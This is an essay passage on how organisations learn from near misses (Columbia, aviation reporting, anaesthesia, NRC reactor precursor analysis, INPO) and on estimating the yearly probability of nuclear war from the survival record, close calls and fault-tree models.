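To study how near misses affect less dangerous decisions, researchers describe a near miss to some people and not to others, then compare what the two groups choose. Nobody can run a similar experiment on the false alarms of 1979, because it would mean repeating them with half of the officers unaware of the earlier ones.

### What people conclude from a lucky escape

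In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to judge the manager of a space project. Some participants read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that only luck had saved it from failing. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed. The NASA employees and contractors made the same mistake as the students.

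In follow-up experiments, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided when to drive it, knowing that they might damage its wheels. Student participants earned payoffs. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on past failures but gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Across these experiments, people who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often.

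This could be reasonable, because surviving a danger is some evidence that it is smaller than you feared. Suppose you think a storm has either a 40 percent or a 10 percent chance of breaking a wheel, and you consider the two equally likely, so your overall estimate is 25 percent. If the rover survives three storms, the lower figure becomes more plausible, and your estimate should fall to about 17 percent.

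Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that participants felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. They suggest that the feeling comes from quick associations and the estimate from deliberate reasoning. If they are right, giving managers a more accurate estimate may not be enough to make them more careful.

### "It did not happen" and "it almost happened"

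Whether a near miss makes people bolder depends largely on how they interpret it. The researchers, writing on PreventionWeb, call a near miss "resilient" if it seems to show that people were safe all along, and "vulnerable" if it seems to show how easily they could have been harmed.

Tinsley and colleagues tested both readings in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise during hurricane season, and running a deep-water oil rig with a storm approaching. Participants varied in how much real experience they had with such hazards. In all three settings, resilient near misses made people bolder, while vulnerable ones made them more careful.

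The more cautious reading of a near miss isn't always correct. In the experiments, the participants escaped by chance because the researchers had written the story that way. A real homeowner doesn't know whether the house survived because of luck or a strong roof, and evacuating for every storm is expensive. The right lesson depends on why the disaster didn't happen, and people rarely investigate that when nothing has gone wrong.

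Most of this evidence also comes from hypothetical scenarios, and someone who has sat through a real hurricane may react differently. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study that partly addresses this by using NASA's own records of in-flight anomalies on uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA staff recognised more of these anomalies as near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the project's importance. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that organisations can influence how their staff interpret near misses.

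### The foam that hit Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam weighing less than a kilogram broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing, leaving a hole. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the wing, killing all seven astronauts.

Foam had been falling off the tank since the first shuttle flight in 1981. NASA's original design rules did not allow this, because the shuttle's heat shield was fragile. But every time foam hit it, the crew landed safely and technicians repaired the damage. The accident investigators later found that the tank had shed foam on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights with usable photographs. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. Managers gradually came to treat foam as a maintenance problem rather than a threat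 to the crew.

The clearest warning came in October 2002, when foam from the same part of the tank dented one of the shuttle Atlantis's booster rockets. Managers asked for a study but let the next flights go ahead. After the strike on Columbia, engineers tried to get photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down, partly because foam had never caused serious harm before.

This made some sense, because a hundred-odd flights are evidence about what foam usually does. But nearly all of that evidence concerned small pieces hitting tiles, and this time a large piece hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. When investigators fired foam at a similar panel, it made a hole about 40 centimetres across. If managers had seen the earlier strikes as disasters that almost happened, rather than as disasters that did not happen, they would have asked what a bigger piece could do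 to a weaker spot.

Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, argued as news of the Columbia disaster came in that organisations repeat disasters because they have no effective system for remembering incidents. But NASA did keep a record, having photographed the foam, counted the dents and held meetings about Atlantis. It had trouble interpreting that record. In a history volume published by NASA (2006), the historian Brown traces both shuttle disasters to a divide between the managers who ran the programme and the engineers who maintained and analysed the spacecraft. Brown's explanation fits the dispute over the photographs better than Cooke's does.

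Tinsley wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that near misses come before most man-made disasters. That may well be true, but its importance is easy to overrate, because anyone who searches an organisation's files will probably find warnings whether or not it had a disaster. To learn how well near misses predict disasters, we also need to count the ones that weren't followed by a disaster, which airlines and reactor operators are unusual in having tried to do.

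### Airlines

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration responded by asking pilots to report their mistakes. Few pilots trusted the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details from them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally escapes a penalty, although this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

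Collecting reports is easier than deciding which ones matter. Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* is about the airline investigators who make those decisions. According to a review on an LSE blog, Macrae shows which rules make it easier to report errors where people fear being accused of misconduct, and which rules of thumb investigators use to interpret brief lapses.

Airlines can also compare what they learn from near misses with what they learn from crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). The board is independent and can issue safety recommendations, so airlines don't have to rely on a rival's account of what went wrong.

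*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether airlines could keep improving once accidents had become very rare. It found that airlines became safer after their own and other airlines' accidents, but learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious. For example, they paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused crashes before. They paid much less attention when an aircraft rolled along the runway when it should have been standing still, which had not caused crashes before (Claims Journal, *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses*, 2016). Madsen nevertheless told The Daily Universe that airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016).

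So even those who learned the most from near misses mostly used them to guard against kinds of accident they had already seen. The release from Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business uses Southwest Flight 1455 as an example of a risky habit that had come to seem normal. In March 2000 its crew landed too fast and too steeply at Burbank, California, and the aircraft ran off the runway and stopped near a petrol station. Nobody died. Crews who had landed too fast before without an accident had little reason to think of those landings as near misses.

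The same weakness had far worse results in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators went back through the flight data and found that helicopters and airliners had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times in a little over three years before the crash. Officials restricted the helicopter route only after the crash.

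### Anaesthesia

Anaesthetists borrowed their method from aviation. In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues interviewed 47 anaesthesia staff about mistakes they had made or seen, including ones that had done no harm. They collected reports of 359 preventable incidents, about four-fifths of which involved human error. The same few errors recurred, such as a breathing tube coming loose or someone picking up the wrong syringe.

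Hospitals could act on errors this specific. Manufacturers built machines with alarms for a disconnected tube and with fittings that made it harder to give the wrong gas. In 1986 Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients. Researchers also studied insurers' files on injured patients, which let them check whether the errors in the interviews were the ones that hurt people.

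Anaesthesia became much safer, but nobody knows exactly how much. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that deaths had fallen from about two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000. Three years later the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse put the figure nearer one in 13,000. The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about which deaths to blame on the anaesthetic. It is also unclear which changes helped. A Danish trial with more than 20,000 patients found that a device for measuring blood oxygen helped staff notice far more episodes of low oxygen, but did not detectably reduce complications. Even in anaesthesia, with thousands of operations a day, finding and fixing causes of harm is easier than measuring how much the fixes help.

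### Calculating how close a reactor came

Reactor engineers have gone furthest in quantifying near misses. On 24 September 1977 a pressure valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators worked out what had happened and closed a backup valve. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there took more than two hours to realise it, and about half the reactor core melted. Some engineers had seen the danger in the first event and written memos about it, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

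The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now tries to catch such cases through its accident precursor programme. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to a committee that in 1978 recommended studying precursors, and to an inquiry after Three Mile Island that called for a review of the whole industry's experience. Analysts read the reports that plants must file about unusual events and calculate how likely each serious event was to end in damage to the reactor core. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least about one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

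The storm that hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020 illustrates the calculation. Winds of perhaps 130 miles an hour damaged all six power lines connecting the plant to the grid. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel still needed cooling, and two diesel generators supplied the power. About ten hours later, debris clogged a strainer on the water supply that cooled one of the generators, and operators had to bypass the strainer. Both generators kept running until grid power returned, about 25 hours after it had failed.

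The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) starts with a model of the plant that lists the possible routes to core damage and the chance of each failure along the way. It treats everything that went wrong as certain, including the loss of the grid and the clogged strainer, along with the outage of a fire pump that was down for maintenance. It gives everything that worked, such as the generators, its usual chance of failing, as if the outcome were unknown. It then adds up the probabilities of all the routes to core damage.

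The most likely route was that both generators would fail, two separate systems for pumping water into the reactor would fail as well, and nobody would restore power within half an hour. Its probability was 0.00023, about a third of the total. In the next most likely, the generators failed but cooling continued for a while, until operators could not vent the building around the reactor and power did not return within twelve hours. The sum looks like this:

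P(core damage, given the storm) = 0.00023 + 0.00009 + 0.00006 + … ≈ 0.0006

After allowing for uncertainty in the failure rates, the analysts estimated an average of 0.0008, or about one in 1,250, with a range from one in 10,000 to one in 500.

The result depended heavily on portable pumps and generators, which the NRC had required plants to keep since the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Without them, the chance of core damage would have been roughly ten times higher. The calculation is much better than a guess, but the analysts had little data on how reliable the portable equipment was, and they used placeholder figures for how often people would make mistakes with it. When they assumed those mistakes were five times more likely, the result more than doubled.

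According to NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, the Duane Arnold plant had broken no rules. An investigation that looked only for someone to blame would have found nothing, even though this was one of the most dangerous American reactor events of the decade. The regulator instead checked what a similar storm would do at eight other plants, then sent the lessons to every operator in the country. NRC's *Operating Experience Related to the Duane Arnold Energy Center Derecho Event* (2021) sets no binding requirements, but it explains which features reduce the danger, such as a spare generator that doesn't need the same cooling water.

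The long record is encouraging. The regulator lists 57 significant precursors since 1969, excluding Three Mile Island. Forty-one happened before 1980, twelve in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and only one since, although more reactors were running in the later decades. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors of any size in 2024 and 74 over ten years, the lowest ten-year total so far. It also reports that emergency generator failures had become more common, a trend no single plant could have seen from its own records.

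We can roughly check these probabilities against what happened, which nobody can do for nuclear war. Those on the list for the years before the accident at Three Mile Island add up to about 0.96. If the figures were right, we should expect about one core-damage accident in that period, and there was one. The probabilities since then add up to about 0.11, and there has been no such accident. This confirms the figures only weakly. Two events make up most of the first total, a cable fire that an engineer started with a candle in 1975 and an instrument failure in 1978. The analysts also did their work after they had learned from Three Mile Island what to look for.

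Davis-Besse, where the valve stuck in 1977, is a reason not to be too confident that plants learn from near misses. It accounts for seven of the 57 significant precursors, including the only one this century. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, even though the plant had more reason than most to look for problems.

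### Hostages of each other

After Three Mile Island, every company that ran a reactor in the United States knew that another accident at the worst-run plant could shut down the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other". In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body to set standards and inspect its members. INPO is the best-known part of the self-regulation that Bhardwaj recommends to AI companies.

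About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. The heads of the companies learn each other's grades at a private meeting, so a bad grade embarrasses them in front of their peers. It can also raise the plant's insurance costs. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and sends the lessons to all its members, which the industry had failed to do after the valve stuck at Davis-Besse.

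INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential. Its members can be frank because they don't expect the press to report their mistakes, but the public has to trust that the inspections are strict. During the Cold War, by contrast, governments kept false alarms secret from their rivals, who had the most use for the lessons. INPO's members compete for some of the same customers, but none gains from a meltdown at another's plant.

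Peer pressure wasn't always enough. For years INPO urged the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little success. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the company, whose top executives soon left. Companies faced both embarrassment by INPO and closure of their plants by the NRC, so it is hard to say how much each threat contributed to the industry's improvement since 1979.

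### The conditions for success

Learning from near misses requires many of them. With thousands of flights or operations a day, investigators can see which mistakes recur and whether a repair has worked. Learning also requires people to report honestly. In October 2018, a Lion Air jet crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft, helped by an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Their written report left out much of what had happened, and the next crew knew too little about the danger.

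Reactor analysts could calculate how close Duane Arnold came to an accident because they knew most of the routes to one. The equivalent for a nuclear close call would be its escalation probability, the chance that it would have ended in nuclear war. Calculating it the same way would require a list of the routes from a false alarm to a launch, with a probability for each step, including what a frightened president would do.

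The system also has to stay much the same, or people will learn little about new dangers from old near misses. The Lion Air jet was a Boeing 737 MAX, whose new flight-control software could repeatedly push the nose down when a sensor failed. Nobody could learn about that software from decades of safe flights in older 737s, which didn't have it.

Hijackings show that lessons from past incidents can fail when somebody is trying to defeat the safeguards, because attackers, unlike ice on a wing, can adapt to what has been learned. For decades most hijackers wanted money, publicity or a flight to another country, and most hostages survived, so airlines trained crews to cooperate. That was the right lesson to draw from the record, but on 11 September 2001 the hijackers took advantage of it.

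Finally, each of these fields has had real accidents to compare with its near misses. Crash investigators can tell an airline which minor faults turned out to be deadly, and anaesthetists learned something similar from insurers' files. Reactor operators have had few meltdowns to study, but they can partly compensate by testing valves, pumps and generators thousands of times.

Nuclear weapons do worse on every condition, but it makes a large difference whether the danger is an accident with a weapon or a mistaken decision to use one:

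| Condition | Accidents with the weapons | False alarms and crises |
|---|---|---|
| Many events | Partly met. The United States has had more than thirty serious accidents, enough to reveal faults but few by airline standards. | Partly met for false alarms, since sensor errors are common. Not met for crises, which come years apart and differ greatly. |
| Honest reporting | Partly met. The armed services investigate their accidents, but protect their budgets and reputations, as Sagan found. | Mostly not met. Governments keep the events secret, and rivals rarely share what they learn. |
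| Known accident sequences | Mostly met. Engineers can test switches, locks and explosives and trace how they fail. | Mostly not met. Engineers can trace faults in sensors, but the later steps depend on what leaders believe and fear. |
| A stable system | Partly met. Weapon designs stay in service for decades, though the ways of carrying them change. | Not met. Leaders, alliances, arsenals and warning systems all change between crises. |
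| No adversary | Mostly met. Fires and crashes do not adapt to safeguards, though a saboteur could. | Not met. Each side bluffs, hides its plans and reacts to the other's precautions. |
| Real accidents to check against | Partly met. Conventional explosives in the bombs have gone off, but there has been no accidental nuclear explosion. | Not met. No false alarm or crisis has ended in nuclear war. |

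The scores help explain why the US Air Force could deal with the danger behind the Thule crash more thoroughly than anyone has dealt with false alarms. Some of these scores could change, though. Yearly meetings helped the American and Soviet navies learn from their collisions at sea, even though they were adversaries. Nuclear states could hold similar meetings about false alarms and exchange records of their sensors' errors. That would improve the reporting and give each side more events to study, but it would not show how often a false alarm leads to war.

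## How much can the record tell us about the probability of nuclear war?

No false alarm has led to war, so any estimate of the probability of nuclear war has to be based on what did happen. In the 81 years between August 1945 and late 2026, no one used a nuclear weapon in war, though a few dozen known incidents might have ended differently. Premise 3 of the argument from survival is that the danger fell. To check this, we would need at least a rough idea of how large the danger used to be and how large it is now.

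### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

The simplest calculation assumes that the chance of nuclear war, p, is the same every year and that one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of getting through a single year is then 1 − p, and

P(81 years without nuclear war) = (1 − p)^81

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
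| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record all but rules out a yearly risk of 10 percent and counts fairly heavily against 3 percent. (This treats our survival like any other observation, which some philosophers dispute.) It is much less useful for distinguishing between lower figures. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 was only about twice as likely under a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as under 1 percent, so someone who considered the two equally plausible in 1945 should now give the lower one a probability of about 68 percent. Yet over the next 81 years, the lower risk would mean an 8 percent chance of nuclear war and the higher one a 56 percent chance. It would take about 330 years without a nuclear war for the record to favour 0.1 percent over 1 percent by twenty to one.

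Statisticians often use a record like this to set an upper bound on the yearly risk. If the risk were about 3.6 percent a year, the chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war would be one in twenty, so they take 3.6 percent as the bound. The record provides no matching lower bound, because a risk of zero fits it best.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an event on the next try, after n tries without one, at 1/(n + 2). For 81 years that is 1/83, or about 1.2 percent. But the rule assumes that every value of p was equally likely before there was any evidence, so in 1945 it would have put the chance of nuclear war in the first year at 50 percent. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low and very high values of p. The choice between the two has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but using the Jeffreys prior halves the estimate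 from the same 81 years to about 0.6 percent.

### Would the record show that governments had learned?

Suppose governments learned a great deal. The risk was 1 percent a year for the first 40 years and then fell to 0.1 percent for the other 41. The chance of getting through the whole period would have been

0.99^40 × 0.999^41 ≈ 0.64

With no improvement, the chance of avoiding nuclear war would have been 44 percent. A tenfold fall in the danger would be a major achievement, but it would have made survival less than one and a half times as likely, so the survival record is only weak evidence that it happened.

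If the annual risk had instead been 0.1 percent for 40 years and then risen to 1 percent, the chance of survival would have been almost the same, again about 64 percent. We therefore cannot infer from the absence of war whether governments were getting better or worse at avoiding it. A constant risk of 0.1 percent fits the record better than either changing risk, since it gives a 92 percent chance of survival. If anything, then, the record slightly favours the view that nuclear war was never very likely.

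Counting years without a nuclear war adds almost nothing to the case that governments learned from near misses, though none of this is evidence that they failed to learn. That case has to rest on the fixes they made, such as ending the airborne alert.

### Adding the close calls

Close calls seem to offer a way around the shortage of data, because there have been many of them and no nuclear wars. The calculation splits the yearly risk into two parts:

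yearly risk = close calls per year × escalation probability

Pelopidas and his colleagues listed 13 close calls, and none escalated. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one will at 1/15, which gives

13/81 × 1/15 ≈ 1.1% a year

That is almost the same figure we got without counting any close calls. Bennett's twenty-five cases also give 1.1 percent, and an imaginary list of a thousand would give 1.2 percent. A longer list means that close calls are more common, but also that more of them ended harmlessly, so each one looks less dangerous. The two effects cancel out. However many incidents historians find, the calculation still depends on the single fact that there have been no nuclear wars.

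To learn more, we have to examine the incidents in detail. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Martin Hellman compares each year to the toss of a coin that has always come up tails, meaning no nuclear war. If the coin landed flat every time, it is probably weighted heavily towards tails, but we should be less confident of that if it sometimes teetered on its edge.

Hellman's best example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when one ran over debris on a runway. A tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Because Concordes had made so few flights, this single crash turned the world's safest airliner into its most dangerous, measured by fatal crashes per flight. But Concorde's tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than one failure in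 ten had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who studied those incidents instead of counting crashes could have seen that tyres kept bursting and puncturing fuel tanks.

A close call adds information in this way when its mechanism shows how many barriers were left. If each of the 13 close calls left three independent barriers, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing, then each incident had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in war, and together they imply a yearly risk of about 0.02 percent. If each left only one such barrier, the yearly risk would be 1.6 percent, even though the number of incidents and the number of wars would be the same.

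For Concorde, engineers could have estimated the probabilities of the last two steps from fuel leaks and fires on other aircraft. Nuclear crises have no comparable source of data. Hellman suggests using failures of ordinary deterrence, such as the outbreak of the First World War, and war games that ended in nuclear war. These are weak substitutes, because the leaders of 1914 did not expect their capitals to be destroyed within hours, and players in a war game know that their decisions will not kill anyone.

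Hellman's estimates for individual steps are rough. He puts the chance that the submarine B-59 would have fired its nuclear torpedo at around 25 percent, because one of the two officers involved wanted to fire it. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American general's order because he feared it would lead to combat with Russian troops. Hellman suggests 50 percent as a first guess at the chance that the British general would have obeyed, since one of the two generals was in favour. A disagreement between two officers shows that the outcome could have been different, but it is poor evidence of how likely that was.

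### The risk from crises

Everyone who estimates the risk from crises has to decide how dangerous October 1962 was, and the people in the room disagreed. Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said one in a hundred, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, thought there had been no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Spread over 81 years, Bundy's figure amounts to a risk of about 0.01 percent a year from this one crisis, and Kennedy's to somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 percent. (Kennedy was speaking of war, which might not have become nuclear.)

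Hellman's first estimate, published in 2008, considered only a crisis over Cuba. As Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, explains, he divided the path to disaster into four steps: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) gives his inputs for the first three. He found three possible triggers in about fifty years, which were the American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. That made 6 percent a year. One of the three had led to a major crisis, and he thought such a crisis had a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to nuclear use:

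0.06 × 0.33 × (0.1 to 0.5) ≈ 0.2% to 1% a year

After the fourth step, the estimated risk of full-scale war was between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. Hellman compared this to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. He called the range a lower bound because it left out every route to war except a Cuban crisis. That would be true if the inputs were right, but the 33 percent comes from one crisis out of three triggers that he picked himself. If that figure is too high, the estimate could exceed the true risk even though it omits other routes to war.

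Hellman later preferred a simpler method, which estimates the risk only to the nearest factor of ten. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, argues that 10 percent a year is too high, because the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving sixty years of it. He considers 0.1 percent too low, because it implies that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale nuclear war. That leaves 1 percent, meaning anything from about 0.3 to 3 percent. Over ten years he informally asked around a thousand people, and the vast majority agreed that 10 percent is too high and 0.1 percent too low.

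The upper limit is solid because it follows from the survival record, but the lower limit is much less secure. Hellman supports it by arguing that a thousand years with one Cuban-sized crisis every 66 years would include about fifteen such crises, and that at least one would probably end in nuclear war. If Bundy was right, though, the chance that any of the fifteen would lead to war is only 14 percent. The lower limit therefore assumes that the Cuban crisis was very dangerous, which historians such as Radchenko dispute. The opinions of a thousand people don't help much, because they have no more experience of nuclear war than anyone else.

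Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, weights Kennedy's and Bundy's conflicting figures equally, which gives a 21 percent chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war. He lowers this because the crisis passed without an invasion or any similar attack that might have set off a war, and lowers it again because the other crises of the Cold War passed too. He assumes those other crises together were as dangerous as the Cuban one. His final figure is 7.5 percent for the Cuban crisis and 7.5 percent for the others combined, or about 14 percent for the Cold War as a whole.

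This is a consistent way to learn from a crisis that ended well, and it makes the assumptions easy to see. But neither Kennedy nor Bundy believed the average of 1 percent and 42 percent, and a different weighting would have changed the result.

### The risk from false alarms

False alarms look more promising than crises for estimating the probability of nuclear war, because they are common enough to count. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed the other had attacked. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

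In outline, a sensor first picks up something that looks like a missile, and officers investigate. If a different type of sensor seems to confirm it, senior officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If the warning still looks convincing, a further conference brings in the president, who decides whether to launch. The model multiplies the rate of alarms by the chance of passing each stage:

yearly risk = serious false alarms per year × chance that one reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches

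In a crisis, the model also counts a signal that officers fail to explain in time. Barrett and colleagues took false alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983. They put the chance of a new crisis at up to 6 percent a year, with 2 percent the most likely value, and assumed a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days. Because most of the inputs were uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges.

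The estimated probability averaged 2 percent a year, with a median of 0.9 percent. The 90 percent range ran from 0.02 to 7 percent, so the top was 350 times the bottom. Under the assumption that no leader would ever launch on a false alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

The evidence is weakest on whether a leader would decide to launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"*, list one relevant case for calm times, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Yeltsin did not launch. Their formula turns that single case into an average launch probability of one in three. They had no cases for crises, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which averages out at one in two. Both numbers reflect ignorance about what leaders would do. Someone who thought Yeltsin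 was never remotely likely to attack because of one rocket would use a much smaller probability and get a much smaller risk. Barrett and colleagues say that the shortcomings of their approach may be most obvious here.

They also found that assuming fewer false alarms did not reduce the risk in proportion. The same cancellation occurs with the lists of close calls. If there had been fewer alarms, officers would have dismissed fewer of them, so the model gives each remaining alarm a higher probability of reaching the president.

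Barrett and colleagues checked their result against the record of 37 years without an inadvertent war. That record would count strongly against a model only if its best estimate of the annual probability of such a war was above 8 percent, and theirs was well below that. They admit that this test is easy to pass, since many readers would reject 8 percent without any statistics.

Lundgren looked at false alarms and accidents together. He started from a published list of twenty mishaps, most of them American, and doubled the number, assuming that the secretive Soviet side had about as many. He then weighted them, so that a false missile warning counted five times as much as an ordinary mishap during a crisis, and an ordinary mishap in calm times counted half, for a total of 100 units. After adding up how often anyone had mistaken a mishap for an attack, he put the chance of such a mistake at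 1.4 percent per unit, and the chance of nuclear war by mishap over the whole Cold War at 35 percent.

Lundgren counts one mistake, the Petrov incident. Petrov did not believe there was an attack, but Lundgren includes the case because the Soviet system and its rules had produced a report of an attack, and Petrov overrode them without any hard evidence. Removing the incident from Lundgren's model lowers the estimated chance of accidental nuclear war from 35 to 15 percent, so more than half of the estimate depends on how we classify one officer's decision. Removing Able Archer, which is much more famous among historians, barely changes the result.

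### Why do the estimates agree?

Lundgren combines crises and mishaps to estimate a 44 percent chance of nuclear war during the 44 years of the Cold War, or 1.3 percent a year. The estimate rises to 61 percent, or 2.1 percent a year, when Lundgren also allows for crises that could have happened but didn't, and for a large conventional war that could have turned nuclear.

| Estimate | What it covers | Main evidence | Result per year | Range per year |
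|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Any nuclear war | 81 years without one | 1.2% | Up to 3.6% (95% upper bound) |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | Three possible triggers and one crisis | No single figure | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, later method | Full-scale war by any route | Survival, and the dangers of October 1962 | About 1% | 0.3–3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | A launch on a false alarm by the United States or Russia | American false alarms of 1977–83 and Yeltsin's decision | Average 2%, median 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
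| Lundgren | Nuclear war from crises and mishaps in the Cold War | Kennedy's and Bundy's odds, and a weighted list of mishaps | 1.3% | 0.2–5% when he halves or doubles all the main assumptions |

Most of the central estimates are close to 1 percent, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because they are far from independent. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, and Lundgren relied on several of the same incidents as both. All of them also had to fit a record with no nuclear wars in it. Someone who starts out knowing very little and then observes 60 or 80 years without an event will usually arrive at an estimate near 1 percent, whatever method they use.

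The estimates also measure different things, so they should not agree. Barrett and colleagues considered only wars that begin with a false alarm, yet their median matches Hellman's figure for every kind of nuclear war. If both were right, false alarms would account for all of the risk, leaving no chance of a nuclear war started on purpose.

People asked directly for a forecast tend to give lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute (2024) asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people by 2045. The typical specialist said about 5 percent and the typical superforecaster about 1 percent, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. The question excludes smaller nuclear wars, which partly explains why these numbers are lower. The superforecasters' record comes from questions that were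 settled within a year or two, and nobody has a track record of predicting nuclear wars.

The US Congress ordered a review of all these methods in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concluded that there is little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war, and that analysts often have only expert judgement to rely on. The committee doubted that an overall figure would help policymakers much. It noted that few people had tested Hellman's later method. Scouras, in *Reflections*, reaches a similar view after comparing historical case studies, expert judgement, engineering models and the theory of complex systems, none of which he considers "a silver bullet".

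The National Academies committee thought it might be more useful to compare options than to estimate the total risk. In a model by Barrett and colleagues, for example, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders longer to check a warning. A government can see that this might be worth doing without knowing whether the true risk is 0.1 or 2 percent.

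But comparisons need assumptions too. In the model, the risk also roughly halves if both sides take their forces off high alert half of the time, assuming that neither side can tell when the other has done so. Barrett and colleagues warn that if one side could tell, it might be tempted to strike while the other's forces were off high alert.

The committee was right to distrust the overall figures, but they do establish that the risk of nuclear war has not been shown to be acceptably low. Hellman points out that a risk of one in a hundred million a year, comparable to that of an asteroid strike that would end the human race, would be acceptable. Nothing in the record comes close to supporting a figure that low for nuclear war.

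### Have close calls become rarer?

If close calls have become much less common, that would support premise 3 more directly than survival does. At first sight, they have. The seven episodes on all three main lists took place between 1962 and 1995, an average of one every seven years from Hiroshima to the last of them, the Norwegian rocket. If they had continued at that rate, there would have been only about a 7 percent chance of none in the next 19 years, up to 2014, when Pelopidas and his colleagues published the first of the lists.

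Secrecy could produce the same pattern, because old incidents have had longer to come out. The story of B-59 took forty years to become public, and the alarm of 28 May 1980 took thirty-two. Suppose ten close calls happen every decade, and researchers learn of two within thirty years and six eventually. The count for recent decades would then be two-thirds lower than for earlier ones, even though the danger had not changed.

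The best statistics on false alarms end in the mid-1980s, when NORAD stopped releasing its rates. Barrett and colleagues knew of no later American false alarms that belonged in their data, but they thought this might be because NORAD no longer published the figures. Other kinds of mistakes have continued. In 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that had been loaded by mistake, and in October 2010 launch officers lost contact with fifty nuclear missiles for 45 minutes.

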